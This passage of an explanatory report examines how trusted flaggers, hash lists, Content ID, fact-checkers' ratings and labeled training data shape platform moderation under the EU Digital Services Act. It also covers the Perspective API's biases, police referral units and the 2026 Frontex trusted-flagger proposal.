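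The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), a trusted flagger since June 2025, had more trouble. heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports its complaints about how platforms handled its notices. Facebook took seven days to react to one about a supposed animal sanctuary on the verge of bankruptcy, which was selling "handmade" cow shoes for 25 euros that were available on Temu for three. AliExpress deleted none of the three products that vzbv reported in 2025, although one was a children's toy banned from sale in the EU.

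vzbv also complained to the German regulator about Google. These are individual cases and cannot give a reliable removal rate, but they show that some trusted notices fail even when the product is clearly illegal.

HateAid's *Rights without reach* tested how platforms handle ordinary notices, which the DSA lets any user submit. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported 301 items on five platforms after lawyers had judged each one very likely illegal. Platforms removed 44 percent after a simple report in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025.

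The table compares these ordinary notices with e-Enfance's trusted ones.

| Platform | Removed after a trusted notice from e-Enfance, 2025 | Removed after an ordinary notice from HateAid, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 83% | 46% |
| Instagram | 55.5% | 40% |
| YouTube | 34.5% | 28% |
| Facebook | 30% | 41% |
| X | 23% | about 67% |

Trusted notices did better on three platforms and worse on two. Trusted status probably explains little of these differences, because the two organisations reported different kinds of content. e-Enfance dealt mostly with bullying, blackmail and intimate images of minors in France, while HateAid reported hate speech, insults and threats. The numbers for some platforms are also small, and HateAid warns that its results are not representative. To measure the effect of trusted status, one organisation would have to send similar items to the same platform through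 both channels, randomly choosing the channel for each item.

The difference in how often YouTube replied is easier to attribute to trusted flagger status. YouTube did not communicate a decision on 48 percent of HateAid's ordinary notices in 2024 and 34 percent in 2025, but it responded to 96 percent of the notices e-Enfance sent as a trusted flagger. Trusted flaggers may be more likely to get an answer from YouTube, even if it usually rejects their notices.

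### The work behind a notice

Sekwenz and colleagues studied the same system from the flaggers' side. In October 2025 they emailed each of the 46 organisations that then had trusted flagger status. Seven agreed to take part, and the researchers interviewed eight of their staff for about an hour each. They then presented their findings at a 90-minute workshop with seven people from five of the organisations, none of whom disputed the main themes. They did not interview any platforms or regulators.

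One organisation's application took six to seven months and more than 200 hours of work. One interviewee said that there was no specific budget for trusted flagging, which was done on top of other duties. In another organisation, whoever had time did the flagging. An interviewee knew of organisations that do not apply because they would receive no compensation.

Interviewees said each notice takes a lot of work. Staff have to find the content, check whether it is illegal, save evidence before it disappears and write the report. They then record when they sent the report, when the platform confirmed receipt and when the content came down. Some organisations use AI tools that scan platforms for suspicious content, but people still check the results. At one organisation, two people must assess every item. e-Enfance says each report takes it 60 to 75 minutes on average.

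Platforms add to this work by limiting how many links a report can contain. One interviewee said that Meta accepted only 20 links at a time, whereas their organisation used to send everything in one email. At that limit, reporting a network of 200 scam pages takes ten reports. Another could submit only ten links at a time, through an access link that expired after an hour. vzbv also objects to a form limited to ten entries, because fraudsters create advertisements automatically while flaggers have to report them by hand.

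Some obstacles seem to come from systems designed for individual users. One platform required a personal phone number to set up an account, but the organisation's staff had already used theirs for private accounts. Others asked for information again and then stopped replying. One interviewee suspected that platforms make reporting difficult on purpose because removing content costs them revenue. The study cannot test this, and platforms may have other reasons for the limits, such as keeping each report short enough to review.

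Sekwenz and colleagues conclude that trusted flagger status makes platforms more likely to act, and to act faster, but their interviews only partly support this. They did not measure how platforms treated the same organisations before and after accreditation, and some interviewees found the new channels slower than the old ones. One organisation complained repeatedly to a platform about rejected notices, without success, and then turned to its regulator.

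The lack of money probably also affects what flaggers report. An organisation that can spend ten hours a week on flagging can report many more copies of a known scam than harassment cases that require reconstructing months of messages. If platforms and regulators judge it by its number of notices or its success rate, it has another reason to choose the scams.

### Checking the platforms' records

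The DSA requires platforms to publish information that could show how they treat trusted flaggers' notices. When a platform restricts a user's content, it has to explain why in a statement of reasons, and it sends a copy to the public DSA Transparency Database, which also covers decisions that follow a trusted flagger's notice.

Sekwenz and colleagues showed interviewees the database's figures on trusted flaggers for September 2023 to November 2025. Several could not match these figures to their own work. One had sent dozens of reports but thought perhaps fewer than ten were in the database.

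Several things could explain this. The database records only restrictions, so it omits notices that the platform rejects. If an organisation reports 40 posts and the platform removes ten, even a complete database would contain only ten entries. Interviewees also suspected that platforms treat illegal content as a breach of their terms of service, which could hide the trusted flagger's part in the decision. At the workshop, flaggers said they got around the limits on links by typing extra ones into free-text fields, and they worried that these links never reached the public record.

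Under the first explanation, the database works as designed but cannot show how often platforms reject trusted notices. Under the other two, it also misses some successful notices. To find out which explanation applies, a flagger would need to compare its own log with the platform's entries, notice by notice.

In March 2026 platforms published their first transparency reports in a common format. According to the European Commission, the reports use the same content categories as the database, which makes it easier to find mismatches between the two. A comparison would show, for example, if a platform reported 5,000 removals for scams in one and 3,000 in the other, but it would not uncover a notice missing from both.

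Workshop participants also disagreed about how to measure priority. If a flagger sends a notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the platform acknowledges it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and removes the content at 3 p.m. that day, the response time is 54 hours measured from when the notice was sent, but six hours measured from the acknowledgement. Neither figure shows whether the notice had priority unless we know how long similar ordinary notices took. Debunk.org's average of 75.4 hours might be quicker than Meta's usual response to a scam report, or no different from it.

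### What a high action rate can mean

YouTube gives priority to flaggers with high action rates, which is a sensible way to use reviewers' time. But a flagger may have a high rate because it reports only obvious violations, or because reviewers trust it so much that they stop checking its notices carefully.

Three hypothetical organisations each report 100 posts to a platform, which removes 95 of the posts each one reported. The platform then runs a blind re-review, in which other reviewers decide the same cases without knowing who reported them or what the first reviewers decided.

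| Organisation | Posts removed | Posts removed in blind re-review | Action rate on ordinary users' reports of similar posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 94 | 40% |
| B | 95 | 95 | 94% |
| C | 95 | 70 | 40% |

Organisation A is usually right about difficult posts that ordinary users usually get wrong, and reviewers agree with it even when they do not know its name. Organisation B accurately reports posts that almost anybody could identify, so the platform learns little from it that it could not learn from its users. Organisation C benefits from deference, since about 25 of its removals seem to have depended on who sent the report.

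All three would qualify for priority based on their action rates. Reviewers who defer to C keep its rate high, and that rate would then justify their trust in C. Blind re-review would break this circle, but it would not distinguish A from B, so the platform also needs to know how often ordinary reports of similar posts lead to action.

Debunk.org's 99.8 percent success rate probably reflects well-documented reports of clear fraud, though Meta may also have deferred to the organisation. One organisation in the interview study had a very high success rate and explained that intellectual property is "a little more black and white" than political content. Platforms that reject most of a flagger's notices, as YouTube and X did with e-Enfance, are unlikely to be deferring to it.

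The platform must show blind reviewers the flagger's evidence but hide the flagger's name. With intimate images, a victim's statement may be the only sign that the publication was illegal. If the platform hid that statement too, the re-review would make a careful flagger look as if it had relied on its reputation.

Even a well-designed re-review measures only whether the platform's reviewers agree with each other. Estimating precision still requires an outside specialist, who should check rejected notices as well as successful ones. YouTube left up 34 of the 52 items that e-Enfance reported in 2025. Those 34 may have been lawful, or YouTube may have misjudged them. An independent lawyer spending 60 to 75 minutes on each could check them all in about a week.

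## How outside labels feed automated enforcement

An outside lawyer can recheck a few dozen notices by hand, but companies also apply outsiders' judgments automatically to items that no outsider has seen. Software can search for copies of an item already judged, extend the judgment to near-identical posts, or learn a pattern from many judgments and apply it to new material. A single decision can then remove thousands of harmful posts, or thousands of harmless ones if it was careless. The company can undo the damage more easily if it can trace the removals back to the original judgment.

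### Hash lists

When a user uploads a file, a platform can compute its hash and check it against a list of known items. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared list for technology companies that supports both cryptographic and perceptual hashes. Cryptographic hashes match only exact copies. Perceptual hashes also match files that look similar, such as a cropped or lower-quality copy of a picture, but they can match a different picture by mistake.

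The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and gets it removed, started its own hash list in 2015. An assessor grades the severity of every image or video that IWF's analysts find and records what it shows, and a separate team checks the assessments. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the list had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, and 54 members subscribed to it. IWF added 317,101 of those hashes that year. Its assessors also reviewed almost 200,000 other images and videos to check the grading or add detail.

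Some of these judgments depend on data from another supplier, the UK government's Child Abuse Image Database. IWF must be certain that the person in a picture is under 18 before it asks a website to remove it, and assessors cannot always tell whether someone is 17 or 19. The database can settle the question if the police have already identified the victim.

The size of the list does not show how many uploads it blocks, since one hash can stop any number of copies. If IWF finds a mistake, it can take the hash off the list, and members that use the updated list will stop blocking the file. But according to IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, safety technology companies can create their own hashes from IWF's images, and they would have to delete those separately. IWF describes its internal checks in some detail, but its account of the list gives no procedure for outsiders to contest an entry.

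GIFCT's list covers terrorist and violent extremist content. The member companies supply the hashes, so each has access to outside judgments from the others. At the end of 2024, the list held about 2.3 million hashes, representing some 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents (GIFCT, 2025).

Each company decides under its own rules what to do when content matches GIFCT's list, so a match alone does not remove anything. According to YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025), YouTube reviews a matching video against its policies and, if the video violates them, removes it and uses it to train its automated systems. Another company's judgment can therefore lead YouTube to a video that becomes a training example after YouTube's own review.

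This review matters because a hash identifies a file and contains no information about the post around it. About 91 percent of GIFCT's hashes are labeled by content type, and three quarters of those are labeled as glorifying terrorist acts. A clip that glorifies an attack when a supporter posts it may be evidence in a documentary.

Members rarely check each other's hashes. They can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback of this kind at the end of 2024. Nearly all of that feedback was agreement, but members chose which hashes to comment on, so it is weak evidence about the other 98 percent.

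A company can withdraw a hash it submitted, for example after another member objects. Privacy laws limit how long companies can keep the original files, so a company may also withdraw a hash because it no longer has the file. If it leaves the hash in place, it can no longer check whether the entry was right. In 2024, a working group led by terrorism researchers recommended ways to make the database more accurate and transparent, and GIFCT promised in its *Hash-Sharing Database Review* to put them into practice during 2025.

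AI developers have also started to join GIFCT, though not every member uses the database. Anthropic became a member in 2025, along with TikTok, Roblox and four others, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

### Reference files in Content ID

Content ID is YouTube's automated copyright system. Approved rights holders, such as record labels and film studios, give YouTube reference files of their works. YouTube makes a fingerprint of each file and compares it with what users upload. A rights holder can block a matching video or collect its advertising revenue. Google reports that automated detection produced more than 99 percent of Content ID claims in the second half of 2023.

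According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, only 4,454 rights holders used Content ID that year, so they averaged about 560,000 claims each. In more than 90 percent of cases, they chose to collect the video's revenue rather than block it.

YouTube restricts access to Content ID because one mistake can affect many videos. In one case that YouTube describes, a news channel uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up claiming other people's videos of the same footage, including NASA's own. The software matched the footage correctly, but the channel had wrongly claimed to own it, an error that better matching technology would not have prevented.

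YouTube can correct this kind of error in the reference file itself. A team uses software and manual review to look for suspicious reference files, and asks the rights holder to check them. The rights holder can cut out the problematic segment, withdraw the whole file or ask YouTube to look again. If the rights holder does not reply, YouTube removes the file. YouTube then releases every claim that came from the file, so one correction can lift claims on thousands of videos.

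Uploaders can also dispute a claim, but a dispute affects only their own video. YouTube does not decide who owns the copyright, and the rights holder that made the claim judges the dispute first. The rights holder has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, or the claim lapses. If the rights holder reinstates it, the uploader can appeal, and the rights holder then has seven days to drop the claim or file a formal copyright removal request. The uploader can answer that request with a counter notification. If YouTube accepts the counter notification, it restores the video unless the rights holder shows within ten business days that it has gone to court.

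Uploaders disputed only 0.51 percent of claims in 2025 but won 67 percent of those disputes, overturning about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 percent of the total. The system's error rate could be higher or lower than this, because some uploaders with a good case will not bother to dispute a claim, particularly if they earn nothing from the video, while some rights holders may let valid claims lapse.

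Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the system more directly in *Out of Tune?* by uploading several thousand private videos containing music. They call the technology advanced and attribute the problem to the institutional arrangements around it, which fits the case of the Mars footage.

### Fact-checkers' ratings

Meta works with independent fact-checkers who rate posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its software suggests posts that may be false, based partly on users' reports and sceptical comments. Fact-checkers also find posts themselves. They research the claim and rate the post False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. Meta does not take part in the rating, and it relies on two professional networks to certify the fact-checkers.

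Meta decides what happens after a fact-checker rates a post. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works* (2025), its software looks for identical or nearly identical posts and adds the fact-checker's notice to those as well. Meta shows posts rated False or Altered to far fewer people. It also restricts accounts that repeatedly share such posts, which can reduce the reach of their later posts, even ones no fact-checker has reviewed.

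Meta generally does not extend a rating to posts that make a similar claim in different words, because a small change can make a false claim true. For example, "the vaccine killed 40 people in the trial" may be false while "40 people died during the vaccine trial" is true. PolitiFact, an American fact-checker that took part in the program, described a broader practice in the United States, where Meta used AI to find similar claims and attach fact-checks to them. Users could appeal a rating, or correct their post and have the rating removed. Meta's account does not include the number of posts a typical rating covers.

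The ratings do seem to work. A researcher in a team led by Sciences Po, a university in Paris, spent 18 months as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP and collected data on 944 hoaxes. The team compared hoaxes that AFP had checked with similar ones it had not, and found that fact-checking reduced a hoax's reach, according to the news outlet Indicator. Some of the effect may have come from users' behavior rather than Meta's penalties. AFP also skipped some hoaxes because it lacked time or could not find definitive evidence, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

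Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking program in the United States. It replaced the program with Community Notes, in which users write notes and an algorithm publishes those that people who usually disagree find helpful. The fact-checking program has continued in other countries. About a year after the announcement, Indicator confirmed that Meta had renewed many of its contracts there until the end of 2026, often for much less money. Meta still planned to introduce Community Notes worldwide. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, Meta called its list of countries with fact-checking "subject to change periodically".

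Community Notes mostly covers different posts from those that fact-checkers review. Indicator found notes on only 3 percent of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, although notes may reach more posts overall. Changing who supplied the labels therefore changed which false claims got a correction.

### Training on reviewed flags

A classifier can cover more videos than a hash list or a rating, because it can act on a video that isn't a copy of another. YouTube's classifiers are the first to detect more than nine in ten of the videos YouTube removes. They learn from reviewers' decisions, and flaggers influence the classifiers by helping to determine which videos get reviewed.

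YouTube does not disclose whether it trains classifiers on reviews of Priority Flaggers' reports, what share of the training data those reviews make up, or whether they get extra weight. Google's guide to its flagger programs explains who can join and how to report, but does not mention training. YouTube probably does use these reviews, since it describes training on human reviews in general and would need a reason to exclude these.

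A classifier is harder to correct than a list of hashes. Somebody can find a wrong hash and delete it, but a classifier has no separate entry for each video, because each training example slightly adjusts a very large number of values inside the model. If an uploader wins an appeal, YouTube can restore the video, but the classifier improves only if engineers also correct the label and retrain it.

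Consistent labeling errors affect a classifier much more than a single wrong label among millions, which makes hardly any difference. If reviewers label every use of a reclaimed slur as hate speech, for example, the classifier will learn to do the same. It can also learn the wrong pattern from correct labels if the labeled posts are unrepresentative.

### Two communities with equal problems

Suppose two communities on a platform, A and B, each produce 500 violating posts in a month. An experienced flagger covers A and finds 80 percent of them, or 400 posts. B has no such flagger, and ordinary users find 20 percent, or 100 posts. Reviewers judge all these reports correctly. The training data then contains four violating posts from A for every one from B, although the true ratio is one to one.

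The ratio in the training data is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the shares that people found:

(500 ÷ 500) × (80% ÷ 20%) = 4

More accurate reviewers would not help, because the 400 missing posts from B never reach them. The platform might conclude from its records that A has four times as many violations as B and send more reviewers to A.

The imbalance does little harm if violations look the same in both communities. If the same scam circulates in A and B, the classifier can learn to recognise it from A's examples. But if people in B insult each other in another language, the 400 examples from A will hardly help.

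Suppose the communities do differ, and the following month the new classifier detects 70 percent of the 500 violating posts in A but only 10 percent of the 500 in B. Reviewers confirm these detections, and the platform adds them to the training data.

| | Labels from A | Labels from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month, from flags | 400 | 100 | 4 to 1 |
| Second month, from the classifier | 350 | 50 | 7 to 1 |
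| Both months together | 750 | 150 | 5 to 1 |

The classifier has widened the gap in its training data. This happens whenever its detection rate in A is more than four times its rate in B. If the rates had been 60 percent in A and 20 percent in B, the combined ratio would have fallen to 3.5 to 1.

People can also slow the process by continuing to flag content. Suppose in the second month the flagger and the users again find 80 and 20 percent of what the classifier misses. They add 120 labels from A and 90 from B, which brings the combined ratio to about 3.6 to 1. If the platform relies less on people because its classifier seems to work well, it loses these labels, and B loses most of its remaining examples.

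Random sampling corrects the imbalance, because a post's chance of getting a label no longer depends on whether somebody flagged it. Suppose each community publishes 50,000 posts a month, so that 1 percent of them break the rules. Reviewers check a random 5,000 posts from each and find about 50 violating posts in both A and B, which matches the true one-to-one ratio.

The sample will also show that people had already flagged about 40 of the 50 violating posts from A, but only about ten of the 50 from B. Engineers can use these rates to correct the older labels by counting each label from A 1.25 times and each label from B five times. Each community then counts as 500 posts.

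This correction is imprecise with only 50 violating posts from B in the sample. The number that people had flagged could easily be six or 14 instead of ten, which would change the weights considerably. Counting posts several times also adds no new kinds of content. If users in B reported only open slurs, the classifier still gets no examples of coded ones from their reports, though the newly labeled sample may include some.

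Sampling also takes a lot of reviewing. The reviewers in this example had to check 10,000 posts to find about 100 violations. On YouTube, where fewer than one view in a thousand goes to a video that breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 views would include only eight or nine of these. Platforms can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where they receive few flags, as long as they correct for this when they calculate overall rates.

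Even with a random sample, an estimate depends on how reviewers label the content. Meta uses labeled samples to estimate the prevalence of violating content. Its estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflows, which affect how they label the samples. Users may not have seen more nudity than before.

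Meta is also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. This could make larger samples affordable, but if the AI was trained on the same labels as the enforcement systems, it may miss the same posts.

### Share within a category

A supplier of a tiny part of a dataset can still provide most of what a classifier learns about one subject. Suppose a dataset has a million labels, and two suppliers each get one label in ten wrong.

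| | Supplier X | Supplier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Spam | Hate speech in one language |
| Labels from this supplier | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the whole dataset | 20% | 0.2% |
| All labels in the category | 800,000 | 2,500 |
| Share within the category | 25% | 80% |
| Supplier's wrong labels | 20,000 | 200 |
| Wrong labels as a share of the category | 2.5% | 8% |

X makes a hundred times as many mistakes, but Y's mistakes make up more than three times as large a share of their category. An audit that started with the largest suppliers would examine X and might never get to Y. If Y's mistakes all go in the same direction, for example because it treats a certain political slogan as hate speech, the classifier will probably learn the same mistake, because the other 500 labels are too few to outweigh Y's.

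Dropping Y would leave the classifier with only those 500 labels, which could be worse. It would be better to find a second supplier for the same language and compare the two suppliers' judgments.

Trusted flaggers' share of notices depends heavily on the category. According to Google's figures for the first half of 2025, they sent 0.003 percent of all legal notices about YouTube but 0.12 percent of those about hate and harassment, a share 40 times as large. Both shares are very small, but ten notices could be a large part of what YouTube received in a language with few speakers. Only a breakdown by language would show whether they were.

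GIFCT publishes the share of hashes in its terrorism database by attack and by type of content, but not by contributing company. Hashes from a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, make up about 5 percent of the database and 40 percent of the hashes that members have linked to specific attacks. YouTube reports that it contributed more than 65,000 unique hashes in 2024, which is equal to about 16 percent of the items in the database at the end of that year if YouTube counts hashes the way GIFCT counts distinct items. Outsiders cannot tell whether YouTube supplied a tenth of the hashes for a particular attack or nearly all of them.

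### The Perspective API

The Perspective API is a free service that scores text for "toxicity". Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. A website sends it a comment, and a classifier trained on people's labels returns a score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) traces how the service spread through comment sections and research. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*.

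The labels did not quite match the definition that Jigsaw gave to the tool's users. Jigsaw described a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The labeling instructions accepted either condition on its own, so a rude joke that nobody minded could count as toxic in the training data.

In Jigsaw's early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Other researchers found that Perspective scored African-American English and reclaimed slurs too high, yet missed much of the hatred against marginalised groups. One study found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

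Selection could explain some of these errors. If most of the labeled comments that mention gay people are insults, a classifier can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of an insult. The labelers' views or the instructions they received could explain other errors. Jigsaw did not document who the labelers were or how they worked, so outsiders can measure the disparities but not establish their causes.

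Researchers then used Perspective's scores as labels. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text for language models and 61 that used it to evaluate them. Google and DeepMind both reported using it as a filter. A filter that wrongly removes African-American English leaves a model with fewer examples of it, and the model may then be worse at interpreting its speakers. If researchers also test the model with Perspective, they will not notice the problem. Some researchers also trained classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective, so a classifier could do well by copying Perspective's mistakes.

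Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without giving users version numbers or a full record of the changes. When researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of test prompts for language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. The later version may well have been better, but its results were no longer comparable with earlier ones.

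*Bye Bye Perspective API* is a position paper that takes most of these measurements from earlier studies. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own findings of bias, which made Perspective's faults easier to discover than those of closed systems.

The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. The labels will outlast the service because they are in public datasets and other tools. Jigsaw's *Research* lists several of these datasets, including one for a competition based on about two million comments from the Civil Comments platform. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it still relies on the same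 labelers' judgments.

Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so researchers can keep studying its errors after the shutdown. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the labeling guidelines and the model versions for each language. Without these, researchers can show that Perspective treated two dialects differently, but not whether the labelers, their instructions or the choice of comments caused the difference.

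## Government, commercial and advocacy influence, and the checks on it

The European Commission publishes the name of every trusted flagger, so anyone can ask whose interests a flagger serves. Jigsaw never documented who labeled the comments used to train Perspective. Police forces, film studios and anti-racism groups all want content removed, but for different reasons. People who study trusted flagging disagree about how much power it gives these groups.

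### Three readings of trusted flagging

Appelman and Leerssen describe three competing accounts of what trusted flaggers do.

Supporters see trusted flaggers as a source of expertise and representation. Platforms apply one set of rules worldwide and often misjudge local contexts, so groups that know a community can correct their mistakes. If this is right, flaggers should find violations that users and software miss, and reviewers should agree with their reports even without knowing who sent them. Flaggers should also cover the groups that platforms serve badly.

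Critics argue that governments and companies co-opt flagging, without being accountable for it, to get removals they could not easily get openly. A flagger's job is to have content removed, and it has no matching duty to protect speech. Platforms rarely face legal trouble for removing too much, and they can blame the flagger if they remove too much. If the critics are right, police and rights holders should dominate reporting, and some of the removals they obtain should fail an independent review.

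Appelman and Leerssen add the view that trusted flagging is mostly a show of inclusion. Platforms gain legitimacy from partnering with NGOs, but the partnerships change little. Evidence for this would be that trusted flaggers submit very few reports and that their reports fare no better than anyone else's. Further evidence would be that platforms talk more about their NGO partners than about the police, and Appelman and Leerssen find that they do.

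The accounts can each be true of different flaggers. Appelman and Leerssen themselves conclude that flagging has mainly served law enforcement and intellectual property owners. They wrote before the DSA was final, and some of their best figures come from two earlier European schemes.

In 2016 the European Commission agreed a code of conduct on hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Organisations tested it by reporting posts, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes through channels reserved for trusted reporters. In 2021 they sent 4,353 notices, 1,306 of them through the reserved channels. Platforms were only slightly more likely to remove content after a trusted report. This could mean that trusted status is only symbolic, or that platforms keep their promise to apply the same rules to everybody, as supporters want.

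The other was Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which made large platforms count the complaints they received from reporting agencies. The table shows figures the platforms had published by early 2022.

| Platform | Complaints from reporting agencies | All complaints | Agencies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 92,424 | 263,653 | 35% |
| Twitter | 7,872 | 67,950 | 12% |
| Facebook | 3,666 | 111,419 | 3% |

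A third of YouTube's complaints is a significant share, and the agencies had no right to priority. But the platforms relied on senders to identify themselves as agencies, and Google said it could not verify those claims.

The numbers under the DSA are much smaller. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, which Euroconsumers cites, trusted flaggers send only around 0.1 percent of the notices that very large platforms receive. Appelman and Leerssen argue that flagging one item at a time "does not scale", because automated systems find nearly everything that platforms remove. The suppliers that platforms trust most have more influence because they feed those systems directly, as rights holders do with reference files, and so have less need to flag individual items.

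The small totals are evidence against trusted flaggers having taken over moderation, but an individual flagger may still be important because a supplier of very few labels can dominate a rare category.

### Police and internet referral units

An internet referral unit is a police team that reports online content to platforms. Britain set up the first in 2010 to deal with terrorism. Other countries followed, as did Europol, the EU's police agency. In 2019, Europol referred 26,262 items and the Dutch unit referred 1,274. The units' remits have grown, and Europol's now includes content that promotes illegal immigration services.

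In a referral, the unit tells the platform that an item may break the platform's terms of service, and the platform decides whether to remove it. This makes referrals quick, but it also worries civil liberties groups. A government that orders a removal normally has to name the law that the content breaks, and a court can review the order. With a referral, the police can get lawful speech removed without a judge. Appelman and Leerssen add that platforms treat police reports with particular care, even where the police have no formal priority, because of the power the police hold.

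Courts have had trouble reviewing government referrals to platforms. Israel's Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the country's cyber unit because the public interest groups that brought it could not prove that the unit's referrals had affected protected speech. To do so, they would have needed records that only the unit and the platforms had.

The best-documented case began in January 2022, when London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review every post containing "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a style of rap whose lyrics often refer to gang violence. The police gave Meta background on gang violence in London and said the track could lead to retaliation. Meta decided that a reference to a 2017 shooting was a veiled threat and removed an Instagram post promoting the track. It then removed 52 other posts containing the track, and its automated systems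 removed the content another 112 times.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review some of its moderation decisions, examined the case in its *UK drill music* decision (2022). It found too little evidence of a credible threat and told Meta to restore the post. Through a freedom of information request, it also learned that the Metropolitan Police asked social media and streaming companies to review or remove drill music 286 times in the year to the end of May 2022. The companies removed content after 255 of those requests (89 percent). Meta's platforms received 21 of the requests and removed content after 14.

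The other companies therefore removed content after 241 of 265 requests, or 91 percent, compared with 67 percent for Meta. The others might have checked less carefully, or the police might have sent Meta weaker requests. Companies usually complied, but nobody has independently reviewed the other removals, so we don't know how often complying was a mistake.

The police did have knowledge that Meta lacked. A reviewer who has never heard of a local feud cannot tell that a nickname in a lyric belongs to a murdered teenager, and in another case such a tip might prevent a killing. But a platform can seldom check this knowledge, which makes the police hard to contradict. The Board's review is evidence for co-optation because it tested the claim of a threat and found too little evidence to support it. The police also focused on a single genre, made largely by young Black men, which raised the question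 of whose speech they were watching.

Platforms do not always comply, as Facebook's response to the Dutch interior ministry showed. A ministry's complaint about false claims may put less pressure on a platform than a police warning of murder.

Appelman and Leerssen expected the DSA to formalise police flagging, but no law enforcement body had trusted flagger status by November 2026. Police can still refer content to platforms without applying for the status, because the DSA leaves voluntary arrangements in place. Police forces that do this have none of a trusted flagger's reporting duties.

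### The Frontex proposal

The European Commission made the first serious attempt to give such a body the status. On 27 October 2026, it proposed an overhaul of Frontex, the EU's border agency (*Commission proposes a stronger Frontex*, 2026). Most of the plan concerns border guards and deportations, but it would also create an Online Monitoring and Response Centre inside Frontex. The centre would monitor public social media posts, notify platforms of illegal content and seek trusted flagger status.

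The Commission wants the centre because smuggling networks use social media to organise unauthorised crossings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts*, cites press reports that social media played a central role in July 2026, when thousands of migrants crossed into Ceuta, a Spanish exclave in North Africa, within a few hours.

The proposal would also let Frontex ask national authorities to order removals under Article 9 of the DSA and to demand information about individual users under Article 10. Jahangir identifies this combination as the centre of the dispute, because the Commission's own draft guidelines advise against something very similar.

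Paragraph 31 of the draft, in guidance to Digital Services Coordinators, states that national authorities that can issue removal orders "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status". An authority without such powers can qualify. So can a department of a larger authority, if the department has enough autonomy in its management and operations and cannot issue any orders.

The draft explains the reason with two examples. In one, a Coordinator rightly refuses trusted flagger status to a market surveillance authority that can order removals, because platforms might not know whether it was writing as a flagger or as an authority. In the other, a platform mistakes notices from an autonomous department for orders, which the department has no power to issue. With the second example, the draft concedes that platforms may misread a notice even when the sender meets the paragraph's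 conditions.

On 17 November, 28 rights organisations called on the Commission to withdraw the powers. In their letter, they predict that platforms would inevitably treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". They also doubt that national authorities would judge an EU agency's requests independently, or that users could meaningfully challenge the result. EFF, one of the 28, also objects to Frontex itself. Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, accuses the agency of failing to protect people against serious human rights violations.

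The Commission replies that its proposal preserves the distinction between notices and orders. Platforms would still decide what to do about a notice, and national authorities would still decide whether to issue an order. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that Frontex would have to apply for trusted flagger status like anyone else. She expected regulators to approve the application because of the agency's "special expertise".

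Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, says the proposal goes against the draft guidelines. Read literally, it may not, because paragraph 31 covers national authorities with the power to issue orders, whereas Frontex is an EU agency that could only ask for them. Ordinary flaggers can also turn to the authorities. In the 2021 test of the hate speech code, organisations took 315 cases to the police or another national body as well as to the platform.

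The reason behind the paragraph does apply to Frontex. A platform that rejected a Frontex notice would know that the agency could ask for an order the next day, and a request from an EU agency with its own uniformed corps probably carries more weight than one from a helpline. The Commission's reply deals with who has formal authority, but the signatories are worried about how platforms would behave, which a formal division of powers can't settle.

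The scope of the monitoring is a separate problem. Trusted flaggers get priority only for illegal content, but the centre would also watch for disinformation and "hybrid" threats, such as another state's use of migration to put pressure on the EU. Much of this content is lawful. A monitoring system built around migration would probably collect both advertisements for places on a smuggler's boat, which are plausible targets for a notice, and volunteers' posts about whom to call if a boat is sinking.

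Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat in the European Parliament, accepts the removal of smugglers' advertisements but objects to "a broad social media surveillance mandate". Members on the right have criticised the plan too. Frontex tried something similar in 2019, when it issued a tender for monitoring services, but dropped it after criticism over privacy.

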